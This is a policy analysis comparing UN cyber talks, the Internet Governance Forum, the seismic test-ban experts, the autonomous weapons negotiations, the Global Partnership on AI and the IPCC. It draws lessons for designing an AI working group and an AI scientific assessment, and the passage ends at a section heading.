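The Mechanism is a subsidiary body of the General Assembly, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs is its secretariat. It works in five-year cycles. In each of the first four years, states hold one week of plenary meetings and one week of thematic meetings. In the fifth year, which is 2030 in the current cycle, they hold a review conference. Two chairs each serve for two years, and a third leads the review year.

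The first cycle has two thematic groups, one on specific threats and challenges and the other on capacity-building, which means helping states acquire the skills and institutions they need. Both will start with critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, and are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026. The Mechanism's chair, Egriselda López, has prepared for the week much as Gafoor used to prepare his sessions. According to UNIDIR, she circulated proposed topics in August, set up a pool of experts and sent out guiding questions in November.

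The groups meet both in person and online, which makes them informal under UN practice. They can make recommendations, but only the plenary can take decisions. If states want another group, the plenary may create one for a fixed time, and the review conference may add one that lasts longer.

The Mechanism has two weeks of formal meetings a year, whereas the 2021 working group averaged about three, with eleven week-long sessions in under four years. A permanent forum need not take more of a delegation's time than a temporary one, although informal consultations between the Mechanism's meetings will add to the work.

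Every decision requires consensus, including decisions about the Mechanism itself. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* calls the review conference "a revision point, not a sunset clause". The conference may change how the Mechanism works, but whether the Mechanism should continue is not on the agenda.

Since a single government can block any change to the rules, the 2030 review may alter little, even if most states are unhappy with how the first cycle went. In principle, a majority of the Assembly could vote to change or close the Mechanism, or to set up a rival, as it did in 2018. But that would give up the main achievement of 2025, a single forum that everyone had accepted. The founders of a new body therefore have a strong reason to take care over the first set of rules, or to let a review change procedures by majority vote.

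### Disputes over facilitators and access

States spent much of the Mechanism's first few months on procedure. At the organisational session on 30–31 March 2026, Russia did not block López's election as chair but voiced "deep disquiet" about how UN staff had handled her candidacy. According to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*, Russia objected that the staff had started an informal silence procedure without first discussing it with member states.

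The session ended with no agenda for the July plenary and no facilitators to run the thematic groups' discussions. Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* describes the appointment of facilitators as the most significant disagreement. Global Partners Digital's *First Organisational Session of the Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026) reports that Russia, with support from Iran, insisted that consensus must govern everything the groups do, including their agendas, recommendations and contact with outsiders.

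López consulted delegations over the following months and then named the facilitators herself. Australia and Egypt are to lead the group on threats, and Malaysia and the Netherlands the one on capacity-building. Most delegations welcomed the choice in July, but some, including Nicaragua and Venezuela, questioned the method because they thought all member states should elect the facilitators or expressly agree to them. The dispute had delayed the work, but on the same day the plenary adopted an agenda for 2026 and 2027.

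According to EU Cyber Direct, this kind of argument is harder to avoid in a permanent body. States can put up with an arrangement they dislike in a temporary body because it expires with the mandate. In a permanent one, the way the first chair appoints facilitators may become the practice for all her successors. Negotiators could have prevented this quarrel with one sentence in the mandate saying who appoints facilitators.

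The dispute over outside organisations is more serious. Companies, civil society groups and universities can apply for accreditation, which lets them attend plenaries and review conferences and speak at a dedicated session. Accreditation lasts for the rest of the five-year cycle. A single state can block an applicant by telling the chair that it objects, and the rules published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, do not require it to give a reason.

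In 2026, 92 organisations applied, and objections from eight states blocked 50 of them. Canada said Russia alone was responsible for 43, according to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), a machine transcript of the opening meeting. The excluded organisations included the EU Institute for Security Studies, which had run training and published research for delegations in earlier rounds. López spoke to all eight states, but none changed its position.

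The Netherlands complained that the state behind the 43 objections had not explained them properly. Russia said at the July meeting that the organisations it had refused made unfounded political accusations about who was behind cyberattacks, or spread propaganda. It did not explain each refusal individually, and it protested that other states had blocked Russian organisations and owed it an explanation.

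Even before the talks became permanent, states kept the vast majority of outside organisations out of the formal sessions of the 2019 working group. In 2025, Canada and Chile proposed that states objecting to an organisation's participation publish written reasons, and that a majority vote settle cases where consensus failed. Meyer reports that 42 states co-sponsored their paper, but others resisted and the proposal failed. The agreed text only encourages states to use their objections "judiciously".

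The permanent forum prolongs the weakness. Organisations can apply again each year, but one state can exclude them again and can also block a change to the rule. Access may be better in the thematic groups. Canada, Portugal, Colombia and Switzerland hold that the objections apply only to formal meetings and that the blocked organisations may therefore take part in December. Other governments want the same rules to apply at all meetings. If the more open reading prevails, outside experts can contribute to the technical discussion but will still be absent when states agree the text.

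### Whether talks need a deadline

EU Cyber Direct accepts that a permanent forum can take up new technologies as they appear, and that delegates don't have to negotiate over what will replace it. But it attributes the working group's agreed texts to the pressure of an approaching end date.

The last days of the 2021 group fit this account. In the letter accompanying the United Nations' *Draft Final Report* (2025), Gafoor appealed to delegations for the "utmost flexibility" so they could adopt the text on the morning of 11 July, the final day of the final session. They did, and supporters of wider access for outside organisations accepted rules they had tried to improve.

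Other parts of the record suggest the deadline had less influence. Two of the eight temporary bodies reached the end of their mandates without agreeing. The 2021 group settled most of the Mechanism's structure in July 2024, with a year of its mandate left. It was then under pressure because the session was ending and it had to produce a yearly report, as well as because of the more distant end of its mandate.

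The final deadline helped states finish the rules for a new forum, but the 2025 report added no new norms and left open how international law applies to particular cyber operations. Dominioni and Persi Paoli find that on several subjects states chose to postpone further negotiation to the Mechanism. Once governments knew that a permanent forum was coming, they could leave unresolved questions to it, so the deadline put somewhat less pressure on them to agree before the working group closed.

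Supporters of permanent talks reply that scheduled reviews can replace the deadline. At each review, governments would have to show what they had done since the last. EU Cyber Direct finds this promising but doubts that a conference four years away will discipline negotiators as well as "a session closing on Friday".

That doubt seems justified for the review conference. It cannot end the Mechanism, and any state can block changes to the rules, so a government loses little by arriving with nothing to report. A text that states must negotiate every year would be a better substitute, since failure would be visible within months and the chair could not blame an expired mandate. The Mechanism's founding documents do not make clear how often the thematic groups should report to the plenary, or the plenary to the Assembly. Stricter reporting rules might do more to keep the talks productive than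 the date of the review.

The cyber talks also show that a sunset clause can be useful if it comes with instructions to plan what follows. When the expert groups' terms ended, the Assembly had to decide again whether to renew them, which sometimes led to divisive votes. The 2021 group also had an end date, but its mandate required members to design what would follow and to report on their progress each year. Five years gave them time to do that, whereas a two-year term might have sent them back to arguing about renewal.

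### The Internet Governance Forum

The Internet Governance Forum took almost as long to become permanent, but its members never had to agree on a text. Governments asked for it at the World Summit on the Information Society in Tunis in 2005, after failing to agree on who should oversee the internet's system of names and addresses. It first met in Athens in 2006. The summit's closing document, the Tunis Agenda, describes the Forum as a neutral and "non-binding" process with no oversight function. Governments, companies, engineers and civil society groups all take part without voting.

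The Tunis Agenda asked the UN Secretary-General to consult the Forum's participants within five years on whether it should continue. The Assembly renewed the mandate for five years in 2010 and for ten in 2015, then removed the end date in December 2025, making the Forum permanent.

These renewals were easier than those in the cyber talks, partly because the Forum's discussions did not lead to decisions. A government could ignore a discussion it disliked, and it did not need to fight over a consensus rule or the wording of a final report.

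The need to renew the Forum's mandate led to some reform by giving critics an occasion to demand changes, though they might have won some of them without a fixed term. When the Assembly extended the mandate in 2010, it also called for improvements. In 2012 a working group of the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development recommended more tangible results. From 2014 the Forum ran a regular programme of "best practice forums", which collect experience on one problem, such as spam or the organisation of emergency response teams, and publish a report.

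Much of the Forum's detailed work now happens between its annual meetings, in groups that cannot commit governments to anything. An advisory group, with members from governments, business, civil society and the technical community, chooses the subjects of the best practice forums. Policy networks examine broader questions, such as internet access or the fragmentation of the internet, and may continue for several years. Participants can also set up dynamic coalitions on subjects they choose, if they recruit members from at least three of the Forum's constituencies.

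It is difficult to show that all this activity has changed policy. Governments renewed the Forum twice and then made it permanent, but this is weak evidence because the UN tends to renew mandates by default. Organisers around the world have also set up more than 150 national, regional and youth versions. This is better evidence that people find the format useful, because nobody obliged them to copy it, but it does not show whether any law, standard or budget would have been different without the Forum. Attendees also meet in many other places, so an idea they discuss at the Forum and later put into practice may have come from somewhere else.

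The cyber expert groups provide clearer evidence that a body can have influence without the power to bind anyone. Following their reports was voluntary, and most governments had no part in writing them. Yet the United Nations' *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025) cites decisions in which all member states agreed that these reports should guide their use of digital technology. The later working group built on the reports and, in May 2024, launched a directory of officials whom states can contact during a cyber incident.

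The expert groups changed what governments say and gave them some common tools, but there is much less sign that they restrained the conduct the norms were meant to prevent. Meyer observes that states have often ignored the norms, and points to the apparently widespread practice of planting malicious software in rivals' power grids and water systems.

Even that influence depended on a short agreed text that the Assembly could endorse and later negotiators could build on. The Internet Governance Forum produces many reports, but governments have not agreed to them and can easily ignore them. The AI Dialogue's first summary has the same weakness, but the common understandings could give later negotiators a firmer basis.

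## Setting up working groups between the main meetings

The Dialogue meets for two days a year, which is enough time for speeches and some discussion but not for drafting or testing a common standard. Governments that want such work done will have to give it to a smaller group that meets between the annual sessions. Whether that group can finish its work will depend heavily on the mandate they write for it.

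Three earlier efforts had very different mandates. Seismologists spent 20 years in Geneva working out how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 but still have no treaty. The Global Partnership on AI set up expert groups in 2020 and merged with the OECD's AI work in 2024.

### Choices in writing a mandate

A working group's task can be a broad subject, such as AI safety, or a narrow problem, such as what a report of a serious AI incident should contain. Governments agree more easily on a broad subject because each can interpret it to fit its own priorities, and the group can adjust its work as evidence comes in. But members may spend their first year arguing about an agenda, and nobody can tell when they have finished. With a narrow problem, governments know which experts to send and what to expect from them, but negotiators may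 leave out the most important part to make the problem manageable.

Diplomats also argue over the verb that describes a working group's task. Asking a group to "consider" a problem commits governments to very little, while asking it to "negotiate" a text implies that there will be an agreement to sign.

The UN usually either limits a working group to a few named states or makes it open to all. The cyber talks used both forms. An open group gives every state a seat, though a foreign ministry with few staff may be unable to use it. A middle course is to admit any state that sends someone qualified, so that interest and expertise limit the numbers.

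Governments must also decide whether working group members speak for their countries or for themselves. Experts who represent their countries know what their governments will accept, but they find it harder than independent experts to say things those governments don't want to hear.

Decisions made by consensus carry weight, but any member can block them. Voting prevents this, although a government that loses the vote may ignore the result. A working group can compromise by requiring consensus for its recommendations and recording disagreements in an annex, or by deciding procedural questions by majority vote and substantive ones by consensus.

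A working group may produce a summary of views, recommendations, a draft agreement or a practical tool. Whoever receives it needs the power to act on it. The AI Dialogue, unlike the cyber Mechanism, has no plenary that could adopt a working group's recommendations, so the group's mandate should also name the General Assembly as a recipient.

A working group can end on a fixed date, when it delivers its product, or only when someone closes it. A fixed date adds pressure to finish, as it did in the cyber talks. Ending on delivery suits a well-defined product, though members who enjoy the work have little reason to hurry. The chemical weapons treaty's scientific advisers combine the two approaches by using temporary groups, each with a single topic and a set term.

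### The seismologists who prepared a test ban

A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It left out underground tests, partly because governments had no satisfactory way to check compliance. An underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, and seismologists could not always tell the two apart.

The science was political from the start. At a conference of experts in 1958, the British delegation proposed a network of 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land. Some suspicious tremors would still have needed on-site inspection. Soviet experts put the number at 20 a year and American experts at 100, according to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), an account by an Italian member of the later group. These estimates therefore also indicated how often foreign inspectors might ask to enter the Soviet Union.

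Experts continued to meet in Geneva from time to time until July 1973. After that month's meeting, two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete. They wanted a permanent process with a clear political mandate and a consistent agenda. Sweden proposed one, and on 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts.

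The group had to specify a worldwide network of seismic stations, a way to send their data quickly, and centres to process the data and share the results. It did not have to say whether governments should ban tests, or whether any particular tremor was a test. In its report (Conference on Disarmament, 1984), the group described the purpose as helping states with their "national verification" of a ban. Rival governments could work on the same network because each would draw its own conclusions from the data.

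The early mandates were short and each ended with a report, so the conference could review one piece of work before assigning the next. The first mandate covered five sessions between August 1976 and March 1978, the second covered three more up to July 1979, and the third ran until March 1984. The group chose its own leaders and kept them for a long time. Ulf Ericsson of Sweden chaired it from 1976 until his death in 1982, when Dahlman took over. Frode Ringdal of Norway was its scientific secretary for all 20 years.

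Membership was fairly open. Norway and Australia did not belong to the conference but took part by invitation, and by 1984 the group involved experts from 30 states, including China as an observer. The World Meteorological Organization also sent representatives, because the group wanted to use its telecommunications network, which already linked weather services worldwide. In 1983 the organisation approved regular use of the network for basic seismic data.

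Members did most of the work at home. They wrote papers alone or with colleagues from other countries, and the scientific secretary combined the papers into a draft. For the 1984 report they submitted more than 200 national contributions, which the group reviewed over nine sessions. The main text and the recommendations required consensus. National findings, which reflected "the viewpoints of individual countries", went into separate appendices, so a government could record its own results without the others having to endorse them.

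The trials gave the group something to do while treaty talks were stalled. Members had already proposed a full test of the network in their 1978 report. By 1984 they agreed that theoretical estimates could not show accurately how well the network would perform, and that only a comprehensive exercise would. They held three:

| Trial | What members tested |
|---|---|
| 1984 | Stations sent basic measurements, such as the time and strength of each signal, mostly over the weather network |
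| 1991 | Stations also sent full recordings of ground movement over faster links |
| 1995–2000 | A single prototype data centre in Arlington, Virginia, collected and analysed data around the clock, with more than 50 countries taking part |

Up to four experimental centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, analysed the data from the first two trials. Smaller technical tests before 1984 had already exposed weaknesses that a discussion might have missed. Extracting the measurements was a lot of work for some participants, and the group had no significant experience of sending data from Africa, Antarctica or South America.

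Governments finally negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, who all worked at the Norwegian seismic institute NORSAR, report in their history of it, *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, that negotiators "drew heavily" on the group's results. The treaty's monitoring system, which is to have 337 facilities, was developed from the basic design in the 1978 report. The treaty also left judgements about violations to member states instead of its secretariat. The prototype centre ran until February 2000, and in early 2002 engineers finished transferring its software to the permanent data centre in Vienna.

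The treaty also provides for sensors that pick up radioactive particles, underwater sound and very low-pitched sound in the air, and these methods offer a rough comparison. Ringdal (1996) wrote during the negotiations that seismic monitoring was the most developed of the four, largely thanks to the group. Seismology had a head start, since the United States had spent about $450 million on a research programme for it by 1970. But money alone would not have produced data formats and procedures that Moscow and Washington had both tried out.

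Most of this history comes from former members of the group, who have reason to think well of it. The CTBTO, which is building the treaty's monitoring system, also credits the group with keeping the idea of a test ban alive and showing that verification was feasible, though it says progress came "in fits and starts".

The group did not bring about the negotiations, which opened 18 years after it began, once the Cold War had ended. Politics also affected the technical work. The first trial used only the basic measurements, and the Soviet Union did not propose exchanging full seismic recordings until 1986, under Mikhail Gorbachev. The treaty still has not entered into force because some of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so.

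The group saved time once governments were ready, because the negotiators could start from a monitoring design that experts from both sides had tested. They finished in under three years.

That preparation relied on research by national institutes, which their governments paid for. Ringdal and his Norwegian colleagues alone supplied more than 100 papers, and for years American agencies paid for much of their institute's work. A group on AI would need similar backing from public institutes or universities, however much the UN spent on its meetings.

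Brazil and Norway want to apply the model to verifying nuclear disarmament. Their proposed group would develop approaches to verification but would not design a specific system, according to *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, a paper from VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna. That may make the group easier for governments to accept. It also gives up one of the seismologists' advantages, because it is harder for members to test an approach and find out that it fails than to do the same with a design.

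### The talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. Informal meetings began in 2014, and a group of governmental experts took over in 2017. Despite its name, the group was open to any party to the convention.

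In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 guiding principles. Among other things, these confirmed that international humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought, applies to such weapons, and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles gave governments some common language, but they did not prohibit any weapon or define how much human control is enough.

Guterres set 2026 as the deadline for opening treaty negotiations. The convention's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, was the obvious occasion to start them. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, describes a slower plan by Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee. Schialer proposed 15 negotiating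 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

The conference began badly when Russia blocked its agenda on the Monday. The mandate then lost its firmest terms over about two days, as Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, recounts:

| Time | State of the draft mandate |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
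| Thursday evening | All the main terms in dispute, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to spell out existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

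Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and his account of Russia's position in the closed sessions is partly second-hand. Other reports agree on the outcome. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the expert group will draft the text in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) lists Israel, as well as Russia and the United States, among the countries whose opposition weakened the agreement.

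Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that it lacked a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the glass could be half full or half empty, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports.

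The Swiss view has some merit. The group's previous mandate, from 2023, was to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument, and now it must produce the instrument itself. But its members must agree on the text by consensus, and the parties must then agree on its legal status by consensus. A government that dislikes binding rules therefore has two chances to block them, and it can take part in the drafting for two years without giving up either.

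The consensus rule, which critics blame, plainly decided the result in November. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it, easily a majority of the convention's parties. But the seismologists also worked by consensus, at the height of the Cold War, and adopted their 1984 report unanimously. A veto did less harm there because agreeing on a data format did not oblige anyone to stop testing, whereas almost every sentence of a draft in the weapons talks might limit what an army can do.

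Giving the experts on autonomous weapons a narrower technical job would have helped only if technical doubt had been the main obstacle to a treaty. In the nuclear test-ban talks, the United States had made reliable verification a condition for a ban, so progress on monitoring removed one reason to refuse. On autonomous weapons, Russia argues that existing law is sufficient and the United States prefers voluntary norms. Better technical evidence would not necessarily change either position, and opponents of a treaty could point to an active technical group as proof that the issue was already being dealt with.

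Løvold concludes that supporters of a treaty must now pursue one in another forum. A group of governments did this in 1997, negotiating a full ban on landmines after talks under the same convention had produced only limited rules. Russia, China and the United States did not join. A majority can avoid a veto by changing forums, but the countries whose weapons worry it most may not join.

### The Global Partnership on AI

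Canada and France proposed the Global Partnership on AI at the 2018 summit of the G7, a group of large rich democracies. It started in June 2020 with 15 founding members, including the United States, India and the European Union, and had 29 members by late 2022. It aimed to bring together experts from universities, companies, civil society and governments to work on practical projects.

The experts worked in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. One of the first subgroups covered AI and the pandemic. Because the groups' subjects were broad, experts could take up this urgent problem without waiting for governments to negotiate another mandate.

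The drawback was that none of the four titles contained a question that, once answered, would allow the group to disband. Governments sat on a separate council and did not have to act on the results. They could welcome a report without adopting its recommendations or explaining why they had not.

Money and staff were also concentrated in two centres, one in Montreal and one in Paris, which each supported two of the groups. The OECD housed a small secretariat. The projects therefore depended heavily on Canada and France, the two countries that had proposed the Partnership. This got the work started quickly, but most members stood to lose little money if a project failed.

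In July 2024 the members agreed to combine the Partnership with the OECD's own work on AI. The merged body kept the Partnership's name and had 44 member countries, and those outside the OECD took part on equal terms. It still operates within the OECD.

The merger addressed the main weakness in the original design by bringing experts closer to people who can turn a proposal into something governments endorse. The OECD has committees of officials who negotiate common standards, and its members had used this process to adopt a set of AI principles in 2019. The original Partnership's experts and projects carried over into the new arrangement, so this evidence doesn't justify calling it a failure. But it took four years to connect the experts to the OECD, which could have received their reports from the start.

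The merged Partnership also has far fewer members than the UN and does not include China. A UN working group could offer wider participation, but it would duplicate much of the OECD's technical work if it started from nothing.

### A model mandate for a group on AI incidents

A common form for reporting serious AI incidents would suit a first working group. If one country records that a medical system gave dangerous advice and another records only that a product malfunctioned, nobody can tell whether they have seen the same problem. Governments can agree on what a report should contain without first agreeing on who must file one. The General Assembly could set up the group with a text like this:

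| Draft mandate | Reason |
|---|---|
| 1. The group will draft a common form for reporting serious incidents that involve non-military AI, including a definition of "serious incident". | The seismologists had a system to specify. The Partnership's groups had subjects with no natural end. |
| 2. Use of the form will be voluntary. The group will not investigate incidents or assign blame. | Rival states shared a seismic network because each kept its own judgement. In the weapons talks, the dispute over legal status will hang over two years of drafting. |
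| 3. Any member state may appoint one expert with experience of safety reporting. | Norway was outside the disarmament conference, yet its experts became central to the seismic group. |
| 4. The chair may invite companies, researchers and international organisations to contribute. No single state may block an invitation. | The seismologists needed the weather organisation's network. The cyber Mechanism lets one state shut an organisation out. |
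| 5. Members will elect a chair and a technical secretary for the group's full term, by majority vote if necessary. | Long-serving officers gave the seismic group continuity. The cyber Mechanism spent months on a dispute over facilitators. |
| 6. The form requires consensus. If members cannot agree on an item, the chair will publish the options and the states behind each. | Appendices let seismologists record national views. In November 2026, objectors could remove words from the only text on the table. |
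| 7. Before finishing, the group will run two trials of the form, with participants from every region. | Trials settled questions that theory could not, and early seismic tests left out whole continents. |
| 8. The group will report on its progress to the Dialogue each year and send the final form to the General Assembly for a decision. | The Partnership's experts had no recipient with a duty to respond. |
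| 9. Work will start once at least five governments or institutions have pledged staff or money. | National institutes carried the seismic work, while the Partnership leaned on two countries. |
| 10. The group will end after two years. The Assembly may assign a new task after considering the final report. | The seismologists' first three mandates each ended with a report that governments could judge before renewing. |

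In the trials, participants could fill in the form for the same 20 or so past incidents without seeing one another's answers. Where their classifications differed, the group would know which definitions to rewrite. It would also learn how long the form takes to complete, which matters to a regulator with three employees. The group could compare existing models, including a common reporting framework that the OECD published in 2025.

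Line 6 is likely to meet the most resistance. Some governments would object to being named beside an unpopular option, and those that value the veto may see published alternatives as a way around it. As a fallback, publishing the options without names would still prevent one government from making a proposal disappear, though readers would not know how much support each option had.

Line 2 also has a drawback, because companies hold much of the information about incidents and a voluntary form gives them no new reason to share it. The form would be most useful where national law already requires incident reports, because regulators could adopt it without a new treaty. If few regulators adopted it within a couple of years, the Assembly would have good reason not to give the group another task.

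One of the Panel's working groups could start comparing existing forms and designing the trials before the 2027 review, though governments would still have to decide whether to use the result. If the Assembly approved the full mandate in late 2027 and the group began work under it in early 2028, the final form would be ready around the start of 2030, in time for the first review of a renewed Dialogue.

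## Producing a scientific assessment that governments accept

A working group can try out a reporting form, but most of what the Dialogue discusses is too broad for a trial. Governments therefore need a common account of what AI can do and what harm it causes, which all of them are willing to use as a basis for debate. Scientists have written such accounts of the climate, biodiversity and the ozone layer for decades, with very different degrees of government control. On AI, governments have so far left the final text to experts.

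### Three tests for an assessment

Much of the research on such panels builds on *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), in which David Cash, William Clark and colleagues argue that science is more likely to influence decisions if it is credible, salient and legitimate. Science is credible if its evidence and reasoning are sound, salient if it is relevant to a decision that someone faces, and legitimate if people with different interests regard the process as fair.

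A step that helps an assessment meet one test often makes another harder to meet. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), an outside review of the UN's climate panel, gives several examples. Governments wanted to know what adapting to climate change would cost, but there was little peer-reviewed work on the question. The panel chose most authors for its regional chapters from the regions concerned, which brought in local knowledge and spread the work more fairly but sometimes left out leading specialists from elsewhere. Extra rounds of review can make a report more credible but delay it until after the decision it was meant to inform.

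Cash, Clark, Alcock and their co-authors examined the same tests in cases that included American water management, North Atlantic fisheries and El Niño forecasts. They describe trade-offs between the qualities tested, but also say that a report needs a minimum of each and that a surplus of one cannot make up for the lack of another. Different audiences may also judge the same report differently. None of these cases concerns AI, and a panel can't use them to decide how much rigour to give up for earlier publication. They are more useful for working out what a panel gives up by choosing a particular design.

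### How the climate panel writes a report

Almost every government belongs to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988. Its three working groups of volunteer scientists assess published research on the physical science of climate, the impacts of climate change and ways to limit it.

The IPCC's physical science report of August 2021 took almost five years. The dates below come from the IPCC's *Review and Scoping process of the Working group I contribution*, its *Sixth Assessment Report* and its background note on the finished report.

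| Step | When | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Governments suggest questions, and experts meet to draft an outline | September 2016 to May 2017 | 7½ months |
| Governments consider and approve the outline | To September 2017 | 4 months |
| Governments and other organisations nominate authors, and the working groups' scientific leaders choose them | September 2017 to January 2018 | 4½ months |
| Authors write a first draft | To April 2019 | 15 months |
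| Experts review it | April to June 2019 | 8 weeks |
| Authors write a second draft | To March 2020 | 8 months |
| Experts and governments review it | March to June 2020 | 3 months, instead of the planned 8 weeks, because of the pandemic |
| Authors write a final draft | To May 2021 | 11 months |
| Governments comment on the draft summary | May to June 2021 | 7 weeks |
| Authors prepare a response, and governments approve the summary | To 6 August 2021 | 7 weeks |

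Reviewers sent 78,007 comments on this report, according to an IPCC fact sheet on the review process (2024). Authors had to give a written answer to every comment on the first two drafts, and the IPCC published the drafts, comments and answers with the final report.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, attributes such long cycles to the many layers of government and expert involvement. The dates support him only in part. Governments took about a year to settle the outline, and the final comments and approval took three months, but the authors spent almost three years writing.

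In another fact sheet, the IPCC (2024) distinguishes three kinds of endorsement. Governments *approve* the short summary for policymakers line by line, with the authors in the room. They *accept* the underlying chapters without discussing each line. They *adopt*, section by section, the synthesis report, which combines the three working groups' findings. Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) explain in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* that approval requires consensus.

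Governments care about individual sentences in the summary because it is the part people read. Its wording ends up in ministers' speeches, news coverage and climate negotiations, according to *The Politics of Approval*, a scholarly chapter on these sessions. Authors can refuse a change that contradicts the report's chapters, so it is much easier for governments to remove a true statement than to insert a false one. In April 2014, governments approving the summary on limiting emissions cut figures that grouped countries by income. The material remained in the full report, which far fewer people open.

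The InterAcademy Council's reviewers received more complaints and suggestions about line-by-line approval than about any other part of the process. Sessions last several days and commonly end with an all-night meeting, so large delegations and people with stamina have an advantage. Some authors have to contradict officials from their own government, who are sitting beside them and may also be their employers.

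### The glacier error and the 2010 review

The IPCC's 2007 report on impacts claimed that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. The next sentence contradicted this with a forecast that the glaciers would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. The passage relied on a report by the conservation group WWF.

The InterAcademy Council traced how the mistake got through. Six experts had read the first draft of the section without criticising it. On the second draft, one reviewer pointed out the contradiction, and another, Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University, cited research suggesting that some glaciers in the western Himalaya were growing. The authors did not change the text, noting that they had been unable to obtain the papers Fowler recommended.

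The Indian government also objected when a similar statement appeared in the draft summary for policymakers, calling it "a very drastic conclusion" and asking the authors to supply a reference or delete it. The authors removed the passage from the summary, but the claim survived in the chapter, which governments did not review line by line. In this one case, government review improved the science. Officials may know their own territory better than some of the authors, and they have a strong incentive to check a report's claims about it.

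In January 2010 the IPCC (2010) admitted that it had not properly applied its own standards of evidence, though it stood by its broader conclusion that glacier losses would speed up. Two months later the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine the IPCC's procedures. In August the council's 12-member committee judged the process successful overall but found that the management had barely changed in two decades while the work had grown.

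The committee also criticised authors writing about impacts for sometimes attaching "high confidence" to statements that had little evidence behind them or were too vague to refute easily.

Governments debated the recommendations at four sessions between October 2010 and June 2012. According to the IPCC, they set up an executive committee to act between plenaries and limited the chair to one term. They also adopted a procedure for correcting errors, a conflict-of-interest policy and common guidance on uncertainty. They declined to elect an executive director. They also kept line-by-line approval, although the review committee had suggested approving the summary section by section as one way to save time.

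The committee worried that 90,000 comments on the 2007 assessment had stretched the authors' ability to respond thoughtfully, and suggested that they answer the most important points in detail and the rest briefly. The number of comments has since more than doubled, to 206,478 on the sixth assessment.

### The dispute over the next climate reports

The IPCC began its seventh cycle in July 2023, and governments have failed at six sessions in a row to agree on its timetable. In each earlier cycle, they took between seven months and just under two years to agree, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the dispute.

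The disagreement is over the global stocktake, a five-yearly review of progress under the Paris climate agreement. The next one is due to conclude in November 2028, and dozens of countries want all three working group reports before then. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal opponents. They argue that authors and officials in poorer countries need more time to publish research and review drafts. Kari de Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction", but that some of the concerns about inclusion are legitimate.

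Four options remained when the IPCC chair, Jim Skea, suspended talks in Addis Ababa in October 2026. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) sets them out. Under every option, the physical science report would appear in April or May 2028. The report on limiting climate change would appear between September 2028 and July 2029, depending on the option. After almost three years of argument, the two sides are at most ten months apart on the date of that report.

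The dispute then spread to funding, because some countries objected that certain budgets favoured a particular timetable. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa meeting says it ended in a "serious funding crisis". Without a budget for 2027, the IPCC would have had to stop some of its work.

Governments met online again in December and agreed on a partial budget early on the 4th. They put off the timetable until a March 2027 meeting in Singapore, Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports. Skea called the budget a "severe compromise". More than 30 African countries had warned that unreliable power and internet connections would make it hard for them to take part online. A negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten of them took part, according to its *Q&A* (2026) on the December session.

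Skea said in April that the reports could all be ready by the end of 2028 only if governments chose a timetable before the end of 2026. Governments now look likely to miss that deadline, so the reports will probably not all be ready in time for the stocktake.

The trouble with these reports has come from government control of the calendar and the budget, where consensus lets a few countries hold up everyone else. The authors have kept writing throughout, and nobody has yet fought over a sentence because there is no final draft to approve. An AI panel could abolish line-by-line approval and still be open to the same delays.

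### The biodiversity panel

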